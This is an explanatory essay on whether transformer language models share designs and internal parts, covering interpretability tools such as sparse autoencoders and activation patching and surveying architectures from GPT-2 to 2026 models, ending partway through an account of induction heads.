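# Whether neural network designs converge, and whether that makes large AI models easier to interpret

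## What would have to be true for shared designs to make interpretation easier

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. They use a long series of multiplications and additions to predict what comes next in a text. Developers choose a model's architecture, which is the fixed set of operations and the order in which they run. Training, rather than the developers, sets the weights, the billions of numbers by which those operations multiply, by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the predictions. This produces a working system but no explanation of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to provide that explanation by finding the parts inside a trained network and working out what each one computes.

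Interpreting AI models is slow work, and most of it concerns one model at a time. But the models have much in common. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the transformer as the dominant architecture behind today's assistants. What researchers learn about one model could give them a head start on the next, but a shared design is only one of several conditions for this.

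### One token's path through a transformer

Suppose the input is "The Eiffel Tower is in". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. Each vector is a list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. At this stage, the vector for the last token, "in", contains information about that word but none about the Eiffel Tower. By the end of the computation, the model must have turned it into a vector that produces "Paris".

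On the way it passes through a stack of transformer blocks (GPT-3 has 96 layers of them). A block consists of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back on. If *h* is the vector as it enters a block, the whole block comes to two lines:

*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*(next) = *h*′ + FeedForward(*h*′)

These leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step, most of which can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The running vector is called the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so its final value is the original table entry plus everything the layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on this fact. They treat the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, and one layer affects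 a later one only through what it has added to the stream.

The attention layer is the only place where tokens exchange information. It contains several attention heads that run in parallel. For the token "in", a head multiplies the token's vector in the residual stream by one weight matrix to get a query. It uses two other matrices to get a key and a value for "in" and each token before it. The match between the query and each key gives a score, and softmax converts the scores into proportions that sum to one. The head then blends the values in those proportions, multiplies the blend by an output matrix and adds the result to the vector for "in". If a head's weights give "Tower" a very high score, information stored at "Tower" reaches "in". Elhage and colleagues point out that the query and key matrices determine which tokens the head draws on, while the value and output matrices separately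 determine what it copies from them.

The feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The entries of the longer list are the layer's neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly routes information between positions, whereas feed-forward layers often transform it or retrieve facts, so the step from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris" could plausibly happen in a feed-forward layer. After the last block, a final matrix converts the vector for "in" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and in a well-trained model "Paris" scores high.

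The design determines that the model has attention heads and that they take weighted averages. It doesn't determine which tokens each head draws on or what each neuron responds to, which is what people interpreting the model want to know.

### Features, circuits and the trouble with neurons

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about the image classifier InceptionV1. It defines a feature as a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the values its neurons take on a given input). Examples include curve detectors, each tuned to a curve at one orientation. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. One circuit in the essay detects cars from windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom. Barez and colleagues add a causal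 requirement to the definition of a feature. It must predict the presence of a concept, and changing it must change the associated behaviour.

Interpretation would be easier if each neuron stood for one feature, but only some do. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. These polysemantic neurons make connections harder to interpret, as well as single neurons. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations, too many to examine one by one.

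The usual explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored more than two, at oblique angles. Features stored this way interfere, since one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together and the ReLU filters out much of the noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes such a network as a compressed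 version of a larger one in which every neuron would represent a single concept.

It is still unclear whether this happens in large language models. The toy-model researchers said it was very unclear what to generalise to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues also found that neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. In a simple example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A to D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two inputs.

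### Two tools

Either way, the neuron is a poor unit to study, and researchers need some other means of pulling features out. The most widely used is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites an activation vector *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *fᵢ*(*x*) *dᵢ*

where *b* is a constant, each *dᵢ* is the direction of one feature in a large dictionary, and *fᵢ*(*x*) is how strongly that feature is active on this input. Training penalises two things, the error of the reconstruction and the total of the *fᵢ*, so that the autoencoder learns to account for each activation with a handful of features. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with a single block and 512 neurons. They used 8 billion activation samples, trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and concentrated their analysis on one with 4,096. Most of those features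 were far easier to describe than the neurons.

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, however, which raises the question of whether the features are parts of the model or just a convenient way to describe it. Bricken and colleagues say they are neutral on this, but they see similar features recurring in different models as a sign that features have some existence beyond any one model.

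An autoencoder can identify candidate parts of a model, but a separate test, such as activation patching, has to show that the model uses them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines the method as overwriting some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example in which the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and one token position with the corresponding activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the behaviour in this setting. If the output doesn't change, the relevant information lies elsewhere. Researchers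 usually repeat the swap over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

A positive result supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. Barez and colleagues use refusal as an example. Researchers have found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from declining a request, but this does not show that the model represents refusal only in that direction.

Both tools also have to be applied anew to each model. An autoencoder is trained on the activations of one layer of one network, and a patching experiment identifies a component of one network, such as the third head of the twelfth layer. Either result helps with another model only if the two models are alike in some relevant way.

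### Four ways for two models to be alike

Two networks can share a design and have nothing else in common. Pythia, a suite of small open language models, includes sets of models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting points, known as seeds. The models in each set share a design, and they share it even with an untrained network of the same architecture, whose weights are random and whose output is gibberish.

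Two models may also arrange information similarly. Suppose that in both models the vector for "Paris" lies close to the vector for "Rome" and far from the vector for "banana". Their internal maps then have a similar shape, even if no single number matches. Two models can easily have identically shaped maps and different numbers, because the residual stream has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues note in their 2021 framework that one can rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix connected to it, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. The numbering of heads is just as arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, observes that even with the same architecture and data there is no reason to expect the first head of layer three to do the same job in two models.

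Two models may contain the same features. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. A second model has the same feature if one of its neurons, or a direction spread over hundreds of them, tracks the same fact. If we picture a network as a compressed version of a larger one, two models could hold identical features but pack them at quite different angles, so a map of where the features are in one model would not fit the other.

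Finally, two models may run the same algorithm, meaning they reach their answers by the same steps. Gurnee and colleagues ask, for example, whether a transformer trained to sort strings always learns the same sorting procedure.

Networks with the same design and features can use different algorithms or even do different tasks, as an example small enough to set by hand shows. The network takes two numbers, *a* and *b*. One neuron computes ReLU(*a* − *b*), another computes ReLU(*b* − *a*), and the output is a weighted sum of *a*, *b* and the two neurons. With output weights of 0, 1, 1 and 0, the network starts with *b* and adds the amount by which *a* exceeds it, if any. Given 3 and 5, it computes 5 + 0 and returns 5. With all four weights at one half, it adds half the gap between the two numbers to their midpoint, 4 + 1, which is again 5. Both versions return the larger number for every input,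 so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Someone who studied the first version would correctly conclude that the second neuron does nothing there, but removing that neuron from the second version changes the answer to 4. Flipping the sign of the last two weights in the second version makes it return the smaller number instead. The two neurons compute the same features in all three versions.

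The reverse implication also fails, because rotating a model's residual stream changes the numbers at every step but not the procedure. The four kinds of likeness can't be ranked so that each guarantees those below it, so each needs its own evidence.

Researchers define similarity between models in slightly different ways. Barez and colleagues call it weak universality when models converge on algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, and strong universality when their internal representations converge. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish functional similarity (the same outputs), algorithmic similarity and representational similarity from a fourth kind, in which individual components such as neurons or heads specialise in the same way. Trott asks what it means to call two circuits "the same". His minimal standard is that components in each model perform the same function, wherever they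 sit. A claim that a circuit recurs can meet this standard but fail a stricter one, which might also require the components to sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space.

### The universality claim of 2020

*Zoom In* makes three claims and labels them all speculative. Two are that features are the basic units of neural networks and that weights connect features into circuits. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues saw some value in stating a strong claim that might be false. They cited the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839, two of which survived and one of which was badly wrong.

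"Zoom In" gives some evidence that different networks learn the same features. Curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, appeared in four image networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), and a couple of such low-level features also appeared in models trained on a different collection of images. The paper calls this evidence anecdotal, which seems right. For stronger evidence, researchers would have to characterise several features carefully, show that the same features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Finding units in two networks that tend to be active on the same images would not be enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would also tend to be active on the same images, though they are different features.

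If universality is true in the strongest sense, Olah and colleagues wrote, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few models that are especially important to society and hope that those stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues also considered intermediate cases, in which some lessons transfer between models and others have to be learned again. They thought circuits could still be studied without universality, but that the work would be different in kind, as biology would be if each species' cells had their own unrelated machinery.

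Gurnee and colleagues see little sense in spending long hours on the fine detail of circuits if those circuits differ completely from model to model. They would instead put the effort into automated methods and into monitoring high-level representations. Barez and colleagues point out that if models converge only in the weak sense, even a complete understanding of one model, the field's most ambitious goal, might not generalise to others. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) treat the central question as whether findings in one model will transfer to others. They note that the answer may depend on how the models differ, whether in training, size, architecture, or the language or type of data. For differences in architecture, they expect the answer to lie somewhere between full transfer and none.

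### The argument in four premises

The hope that shared designs make interpretation easier can now be put as an argument.

1. Large models share a design.
2. Training fills that design with the same parts.
3. Researchers can separate those parts and study each one alone.
4. Carrying a finding over to a new model takes less work than starting again.

Conclusion: interpretation gets easier as models accumulate.

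Premise 1 is the easiest to check, since the designs of open models are described in published documents. But it is hard to say how much designs can differ and still count as shared. Barez and colleagues list several ways current models depart from the classic transformer block. One example is the mixture-of-experts layers in DeepSeek-V3, where a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks.

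Premise 1 would be useful even if the other premises were false. The equations for the residual stream hold for any standard transformer, whatever its weights, so researchers can use the same software to run the same patching experiment on each one. But for the argument to hold, they must be able to reuse findings as well as methods, and that requires the other premises to be true.

Evidence on premise 2 comes from comparing models' recurring components, such as induction heads (attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has already seen), how similarly the models arrange information, their features, and reconstructions of the algorithms they run. Each comparison tests a different sense of "the same parts". The most favorable test compares models that differ only in their random seed. Gurnee and colleagues chose it because they assumed that changing the seed is the smallest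 possible change, so the similarity between such models gives a rough upper limit on what to expect after larger changes. The measuring tool can also introduce differences of its own. Wang and colleagues compared features drawn from sparse autoencoders, and they trained a second set of autoencoders on the same model to see how much disagreement came from the tool itself.

The literal form of premise 2 is almost certainly too strong, because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes a weaker form, in which networks trained from two different seeds have learned the same features if some rotation aligns their directions. A testable prediction is that tools that work on activations, such as autoencoders and steering directions, should transfer between networks better, once corrected for the rotation, than tools that work on weights. The evidence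 so far comes from a two-layer toy network and from Pythia-70m, which is thousands of times smaller than the models people most want to understand.

Premise 3 is about the inside of a single model, so comparing models doesn't help establish it. The relevant evidence is about modularity, the degree to which a network divides into parts with separate jobs, and about whether intervening on one part leaves the rest undisturbed. The transformer's additive structure helps, because the final vector can be written as a sum of contributions from heads and layers. But each layer's contribution depends on everything earlier layers added, and a polysemantic neuron takes part in several jobs at once. In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues analyzed networks of at most two layers with the feed-forward layers removed. They reported far less success with feed-forward layers, which they considered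 a major weakness of the work.

Premise 4 concerns effort, and testing it requires taking a finding from one model and trying to use it in another. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tried this with a refusal direction, a direction for correct answers and a sentiment detector, across 110 pairs of models from five families with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They used unlabelled prompts to fit a linear map from one model's residual stream to the other's, then used the map to transfer each direction. How well the directions transferred depended on which prompts they used to fit the map. This is the right kind of evidence for the premise, since fitting the map takes little work and the alternative is to collect labelled data for every new model. However, the study covers only directions for concepts that the experimenters had already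 picked out, and a direction indicates where a model represents something without explaining how the model computes it. The study therefore leaves open whether a circuit would transfer as easily.

In premise 4, "easier" means that interpreting a new model takes less work with earlier findings than without them. The work left to do could still grow from one model to the next, even if every earlier finding carried over, because a larger model may contain all the parts of a smaller one and many more.

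## Whether large language models share one design

GPT-2 came out in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out in December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 is more than four hundred times the size of GPT-2, yet Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a running survey of published designs, that the two are still very similar in structure. Premise 1 rests on this similarity. How similar large language models are depends on the level of detail at which they are compared, and they have become less alike since about 2025.

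### The Llama recipe

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters (weights) that Meta released to researchers. It listed three main differences from the 2017 transformer. Later Llama models added a fourth, grouped-query attention. These four changes make up the Llama recipe, and each addressed a particular problem.

One is about normalisation, the rescaling step that the two-line description of a block left out. Without it, activations can grow or shrink from layer to layer until training fails. The 2017 design rescaled the running vector after every addition:

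*h*′ = Norm(*h* + Attention(*h*))

LLaMA, like GPT-2 before it, rescales only the copy that the layer reads:

*h*′ = *h* + Attention(Norm(*h*))

In the older version, every layer rescales everything earlier layers added, whereas in the newer one the residual stream is a plain running sum. Elhage and colleagues built their framework on this property. Developers had another reason for the change. As Raschka recounts, Xiong and colleagues showed in 2020 that normalising first gives better-behaved gradients (the values used to adjust each weight) at the start of training.

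LLaMA also uses a simpler formula for the rescaling. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the mean:

RMSNorm(*x*) = *γ* · *x* / RMS(*x*), where RMS(*x*) = √(mean of *xᵢ*²)

Here *γ* is a learned scale for each entry. With *γ* set to 1, RMSNorm turns (1, 7) into (0.2, 1.4), while LayerNorm turns it into (−1, 1). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes RMSNorm as slightly faster than LayerNorm, with the same quality.

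Word order was another problem. A head's score for two tokens depends only on their vectors, so the model needs some way to mark which token comes where. The 2017 transformer added a fixed pattern of sine waves to each token's vector at the input, and GPT-2 learned a separate vector for each position. Both methods record absolute positions, although what matters to a head is often distance, as in "the previous word". Rotary position encoding leaves the token vectors alone and rotates the queries and keys instead. It takes their entries in pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position *m*, it turns the arrow by an angle of *m*θ. If the query's arrow originally pointed at angle α and the key's at angle β, the pair contributes

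|*q*| |*k*| cos(α − β + (*m* − *n*)θ)

to the score of a query at position *m* and a key at position *n*. Only the difference *m* − *n* appears, so the same two words score the same at positions 5 and 3 as at positions 105 and 103. Each pair of entries has its own θ, ranging from one radian per token down to about one ten-thousandth of that, so some pairs register short distances and others long ones.

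The gated feed-forward layer, SwiGLU, addressed a less definite problem: it simply predicts a little better for the same number of weights. A plain feed-forward layer has two matrices, and the gated version has three. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), whose test models still follow the Llama design, gives the formula as

MLP(*x*) = *W*(down) [ SiLU(*W*(gate) *x*) ⊙ *W*(up) *x* ]

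SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Each neuron's value is now the product of two numbers computed from the token's vector, so one can scale the other. LLaMA narrows the layer from 4*d* to 8*d*/3, where *d* is the length of the token's vector, so that the third matrix doesn't add to the total number of weights. Two matrices of width 4*d* hold 8*d*² weights, the same as three of width 8*d*/3.

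Grouped-query attention saves memory. While a model writes, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache so that it needn't compute them again. The cache takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

for each token. In classic multi-head attention every head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention several heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 32 query heads of size 128, but only 8 key-value heads. At two bytes per number it stores 128 KiB per token, or 16 GiB for a full context of 128K tokens. With 32 key-value heads it would need 64 GiB.

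### Latent attention and experts

DeepSeek-V3 keeps most of the recipe and changes two parts. Its latent attention compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector, which it stores and expands again when an attention head uses it. Kimi K2.5 has the same kind of attention and stores 68.6 KiB per token, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of fact sheets on published models. That is just over half the figure for Llama 3.1 8B, although Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters.

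The other change is the mixture of experts. In 58 of its 61 blocks, DeepSeek-V3 replaces the feed-forward layer with 256 smaller ones, the experts, and a router that picks eight of them for each token. One further expert, the shared expert, works on every token. The router is a small matrix that turns the token's vector into a score *sᵢ* for each expert. The layer then computes

*y* = Shared(*x*) + Σ *gᵢ* *Eᵢ*(*x*), with *gᵢ* = *sᵢ* / Σ *sⱼ*

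where both sums run over the chosen experts only. Suppose there are four experts, A to D, with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the router picks two. It takes A and B and gives them weights of 0.625 and 0.375. C and D do no work on this token, which is how DeepSeek-V3 can hold 671 billion parameters and use only 37 billion at a time.

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, because an expert that gets slightly more tokens gets more training, improves, and then receives still more. Developers used to add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but the penalty competes with the goal of predicting text. DeepSeek-V3 instead adds an adjustable bonus to each expert's score when the router chooses experts, but not when it sets their weights. Suppose C has received too few tokens and gets a bonus of 0.2. Its selection score rises from 0.15 to 0.35, so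 the router picks it instead of B. The weights still come from the original scores, 0.5 for A and 0.15 for C, so A gets a weight of 0.77 and C gets 0.23.

The table adds the Marin project's base model from November 2026 to show how much of the recipe was still in use then.

| | Transformer (2017) | GPT-2 (2019) | LLaMA (2023) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Marin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.2 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 to 65 billion | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 535 billion, 23 billion active |
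| Normalisation | LayerNorm after each addition | LayerNorm before each layer | RMSNorm before each layer | RMSNorm before each layer | not listed |
| Position | sine waves added to the input | learned vectors added to the input | rotary | rotary | rotary in local layers, none in global ones |
| Feed-forward layer | ReLU | GELU, a smooth form of ReLU | SwiGLU | SwiGLU; 8 of 256 experts plus 1 shared | SwiGLU; 8 of 384 experts plus 2 shared |
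| Attention | multi-head | multi-head | multi-head; grouped-query in later Llamas | latent | grouped-query; 36 of 48 layers reach back only 2,048 tokens |

Marin's position encoding, feed-forward layer and attention all differ from those of the 2017 transformer. The differences between the third and fifth columns are mostly additions and restrictions.

### Counting designs

The convergence was abrupt, according to a comparison of 53 widely discussed models from 2017 to 2025. The 15 models released before LLaMA used five methods of encoding position, and only three of those models (GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and PaLM) used rotary encoding. All 38 models from LLaMA onwards use it in at least some layers. RMSNorm appears in 2 of the 15 earlier models and 34 of the 38 later ones. The 38 models reflect fewer than 38 separate decisions, since the list includes two sizes of Llama 3 as well as DeepSeek R1,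 which reuses the architecture of DeepSeek-V3.

A second count, Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, covers only the attention mechanisms of the 101 models in his gallery on 3 September 2026. Grouped-query attention and its close relatives appear in 65 of them and latent attention in 24. Fifteen have linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of earlier tokens instead of a growing cache, and seven have Mamba-type or other recurrent layers, which work similarly. Only GPT-2 and two models from the Allen Institute for AI still use classic multi-head attention.

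A model can fall into several of these categories, so the numbers don't add up to 101. The counts are also imprecise. The gallery describes Ornith 1.5 as having the same layout as Qwen3.6 35B, but puts only Ornith in the grouped-query category. Raschka picks the models himself and includes some that are existing models retrained by other developers. The counts are good enough to show that classic multi-head attention has nearly disappeared from the collection and that at least a fifth of the models in it mix attention with something else, but they can't show how common these designs are among all models in use.

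### New variety in 2026

The gallery looks quite different by late 2026. Of its 23 entries dated October or November of that year, 18 are mixtures of experts. Only two apply full attention in every layer as Llama does, and one of those is a research model built on an existing Qwen design. The other 21 restrict most layers to a window of recent tokens, select a limited number of tokens to attend to, compress the cache, or replace some attention layers with recurrent or convolutional ones.

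The MiniMax models made this change within a year. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, described MiniMax M2.5, released in February, as a fairly classic design with plain grouped-query attention. Its successor in June, MiniMax M3, used sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers, computing scores in those layers for only a selection of earlier tokens. The next version, in October, used sparse attention in all 60.

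Other changes affect the stack of layers. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, sends every token through layers 27 to 54 twice, so its 78 distinct layers produce 106 steps. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle twelve layers three times. Tencent's Hy4 has four parallel residual streams, where the standard transformer has one. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro add connections that let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier groups of layers. Some models also have a lookup memory. A 1.6-trillion-parameter model from Meituan keeps about 135 billion of its parameters in tables indexed by short sequences of tokens, so it can find an entry without calculation.

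These designs also differ from one another. Hy4 has several residual streams but no looped layers, while GLM-5.4 does have looped layers. Among mixture-of-experts models, Kimi K3 routes each token to 16 of 896 experts, and one of MiniMax's models routes each token to 4 of 128. In 2024, a researcher who knew Llama knew most of the design of the next open model to appear, but by the end of 2026 researchers could no longer count on that.

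### The level at which models still agree

A model's basic structure can be considered separately from its components and its layout. This structure consists of the residual stream and two alternating kinds of layers, one that moves information between tokens and one that processes each token alone.

Even designs that researchers choose for contrast share this basic structure. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) compares GPT-2 with LLaMA and lists differences in the normalisation formula, the activation function, the number of matrices in the feed-forward layer, and whether layers have bias vectors (constants added to their output). The models in *Delta-Matching* (2026) differ more. One has 28 attention layers and no recurrent layers, while in others three out of four layers are recurrent. All of them apply RMSNorm before each layer and use SwiGLU, so they differ only in the part that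 moves information between tokens.

Models differ more in their components. Raschka points out that OLMo 2 normalises a layer's output rather than its input, and that Google's Gemma 3 does both. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B has no gate in its feed-forward layers. Cohere's Command A+ runs attention and the feed-forward part in parallel, so neither uses the other's output from the same layer. Several models from late 2026 use no position encoding in the layers that attend to the whole context. There is little agreement on layout, meaning which kind of layer goes where and how many experts there are.

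Premise 1 therefore holds down to the level of components for most open models from 2023 to 2025. For those from late 2026, it holds only for the overall structure, and even there some models are exceptions because they have four residual streams or reuse a layer, which doesn't fit the two-line description of a block. This shared structure is enough to apply methods that work on a running vector, such as sparse autoencoders and activation patching, to nearly every model, but not methods that examine attention patterns. In Kimi K3, for example, 69 of 93 layers use linear attention and have no softmax pattern to examine.

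### Why the designs converged

Designs may have converged because these choices work best, because developers copied models that were already public, or because they suit the available chips and software. The cause matters for planning because convergence should last longer if these choices work best than if it comes from copying or from one generation of hardware.

Controlled comparisons give some support to the idea that shared design choices spread because they work better. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase. They trained each version with about as many parameters or as much computation as a standard model with 223 million parameters. Most changes gave no meaningful improvement, but RMSNorm and SwiGLU, both of which LLaMA used two years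 later, did. RMSNorm lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.821 and made training about 5 per cent faster. SwiGLU lowered the loss to 1.789 and raised the average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 71.7 to 76.0.

The SwiGLU result isn't wholly independent, because Noam Shazeer, who proposed SwiGLU, co-wrote the paper. GeGLU, a close relative, did equally well, with a loss of 1.792 and a score of 76.0. So the experiment is evidence for gated layers in general, but not for choosing SwiGLU, which became standard, over GeGLU.

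Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with Llama's design as the baseline. They trained 19 newer variants with 1.2 billion parameters on the same data and with the same settings, and averaged scores over 12 tasks. They also trained the baseline from three seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance. Two variants beat the baseline after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. One of these, which normalises after the feed-forward layer, failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid function lowered the average score by 16 percentage points, even though the loss rose by only 2.4 per cent.

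This makes the Llama recipe look hard to beat, but the test was biased in its favour because every variant had to use the same training settings, with no tuning of its own. Fedus and colleagues had checked how much tuning matters by tuning one unsuccessful design, the Universal Transformer, in 25 ways. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the standard model's 2.182, but one case can't show how much tuning would help the other designs. The results may also depend on scale. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, multiple residual streams and attention over earlier layers' outputs both did worse than the standard design, yet Hy4 and Kimi K3 use versions of them. Zhao and colleagues had simplified the multi-stream design to fit their code, and they accept that either idea may help in much larger models.

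Their results at 3 billion parameters also favor the variants more than a reader would expect from the paper's title. All seven promising variants that finished training scored 0.9 to 1.7 points above the standard model. But they compared all seven with a single run of the standard model, so one unlucky run would have made every variant look better by comparison.

There may be no single best design. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compared basic designs on five synthetic tasks under identical training. A Mamba-type model did best on tasks that test knowledge, and a Llama-type model did best on those that test depth of reasoning and grasp of structure. A linear-attention model beat the Llama type on breadth of reasoning.

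Developers openly acknowledge copying earlier designs. Touvron and colleagues name an earlier model for each of their three changes: GPT-3 for normalising first, PaLM for SwiGLU and GPT-Neo for rotary encoding. *Instella* (2025), which describes a 3-billion-parameter model, justifies RMSNorm partly by citing LLaMA. According to Raschka, Kimi K2 is a scaled-up DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large 3 adopted the same architecture, GLM-5 adopted DeepSeek's attention mechanism, and Nanbeige 4.1 has the same components as Llama 3.2.

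Copying makes agreement weaker evidence of quality. Suppose two options are equally likely to be the better one, and a team that tests them picks the better one 70 per cent of the time. If ten teams test independently and all choose the same option, the odds that it is better are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If one team tests and nine copy it, the odds stay at 7 to 3. Real cases lie between the two, since a team that copies a design would probably notice if it trained badly. A developer has good reason to copy a design that is known to work when most modifications fail and training runs are expensive, but copying would keep an adequate design in use about as well as the best one.

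Hooker (2020) named the third explanation in *The Hardware Lottery*. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She argued that specialised chips make it increasingly costly to pursue ideas they don't suit. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this argument to transformers, suggesting that chips optimised for them could lead the field to neglect other kinds of model that might prove better in the long run.

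Grouped-query attention fits this explanation best. It is designed to save memory, and Raschka reports that it was worse at prediction than classic multi-head attention in DeepSeek's own tests. Two methods from the 2021 experiments may also fit it, since both improved results but neither became standard. A mixture of softmaxes, which is a way of computing the output probabilities, made training almost 40 per cent slower. Product key memory, a type of lookup memory, ran at 0.25 training steps per second against 3.5 for the standard model, partly because the software ran it inefficiently. Lookup memory of a different kind is now back in large models, which suggests that poor software support, rather than a lack of merit, may have held the idea back.

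Developers adopted the parts of the common design for different reasons. Normalising first has the strongest case for having spread because it works better, since large models can fail to train with the alternative. Gated layers have a small measured advantage, but most developers probably chose SwiGLU over an equally good variant by copying earlier models. Grouped-query attention spread because it reduces the memory needed to run a model. Saving memory also seems to be the reason for much of the new variety. Contexts of a million tokens require a very large cache, and many of the new attention designs shrink it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, adds less than 10 KiB per token to its main cache, compared with 128 KiB for Llama 3.1 8B. If so, the need to save memory now leads developers to different designs, although it once led them to a common one, and there is little reason to expect attention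 layers to converge soon.

### Closed models

All of this evidence comes from models whose designs are public. Raschka's count of 101 models includes no Claude or Gemini model, and its only OpenAI models are GPT-2 and the two open-weight gpt-oss models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's architecture and size. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how many layers a model has, whether it uses experts, what kind of attention it uses, or whether it has a single residual stream.

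The open models that these companies release suggest that their closed models may share a design too. The two gpt-oss models and Google's Gemma models combine grouped-query attention with sliding windows, as many other open models do. Developers can also hire from one another and read the same papers, which probably keeps their designs similar. But a company may keep its most valuable ideas for its flagship, and an open model meant for a laptop faces different constraints from one meant for a data centre. Premise 1 is therefore a reasonable guess about the closed flagships, but only their developers can check it.

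## Parts that recur from model to model

The best evidence for premise 2, that models with a shared design develop the same parts in training, comes from attention heads. A few kinds of head appear in model after model. Some single neurons also recur, but researchers know more about the heads.

### How an induction head works

The best-known kind is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. After the tokens "Mrs", "Quill", "waved", "." and "Mrs", the likely next token is "Quill", because "Quill" followed "Mrs" last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that two heads in different layers produce this prediction together.

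The first is a previous-token head in an early layer. At position 2 it attends to position 1 and adds a copy of "Mrs" to the vector for "Quill". That vector now encodes both the current token, "Quill", and the one before it, "Mrs". The head does the same at every other position, so the vector for "waved" gets a copy of "Quill".

The induction head itself sits in a later layer. At position 5 it makes a query from "Mrs". Its key matrix largely ignores the token at each position and picks up the copy of the token before. The score for position *j* is

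*sⱼ* = (*W*(query) *h₅*) · (*W*(key) *hⱼ*)

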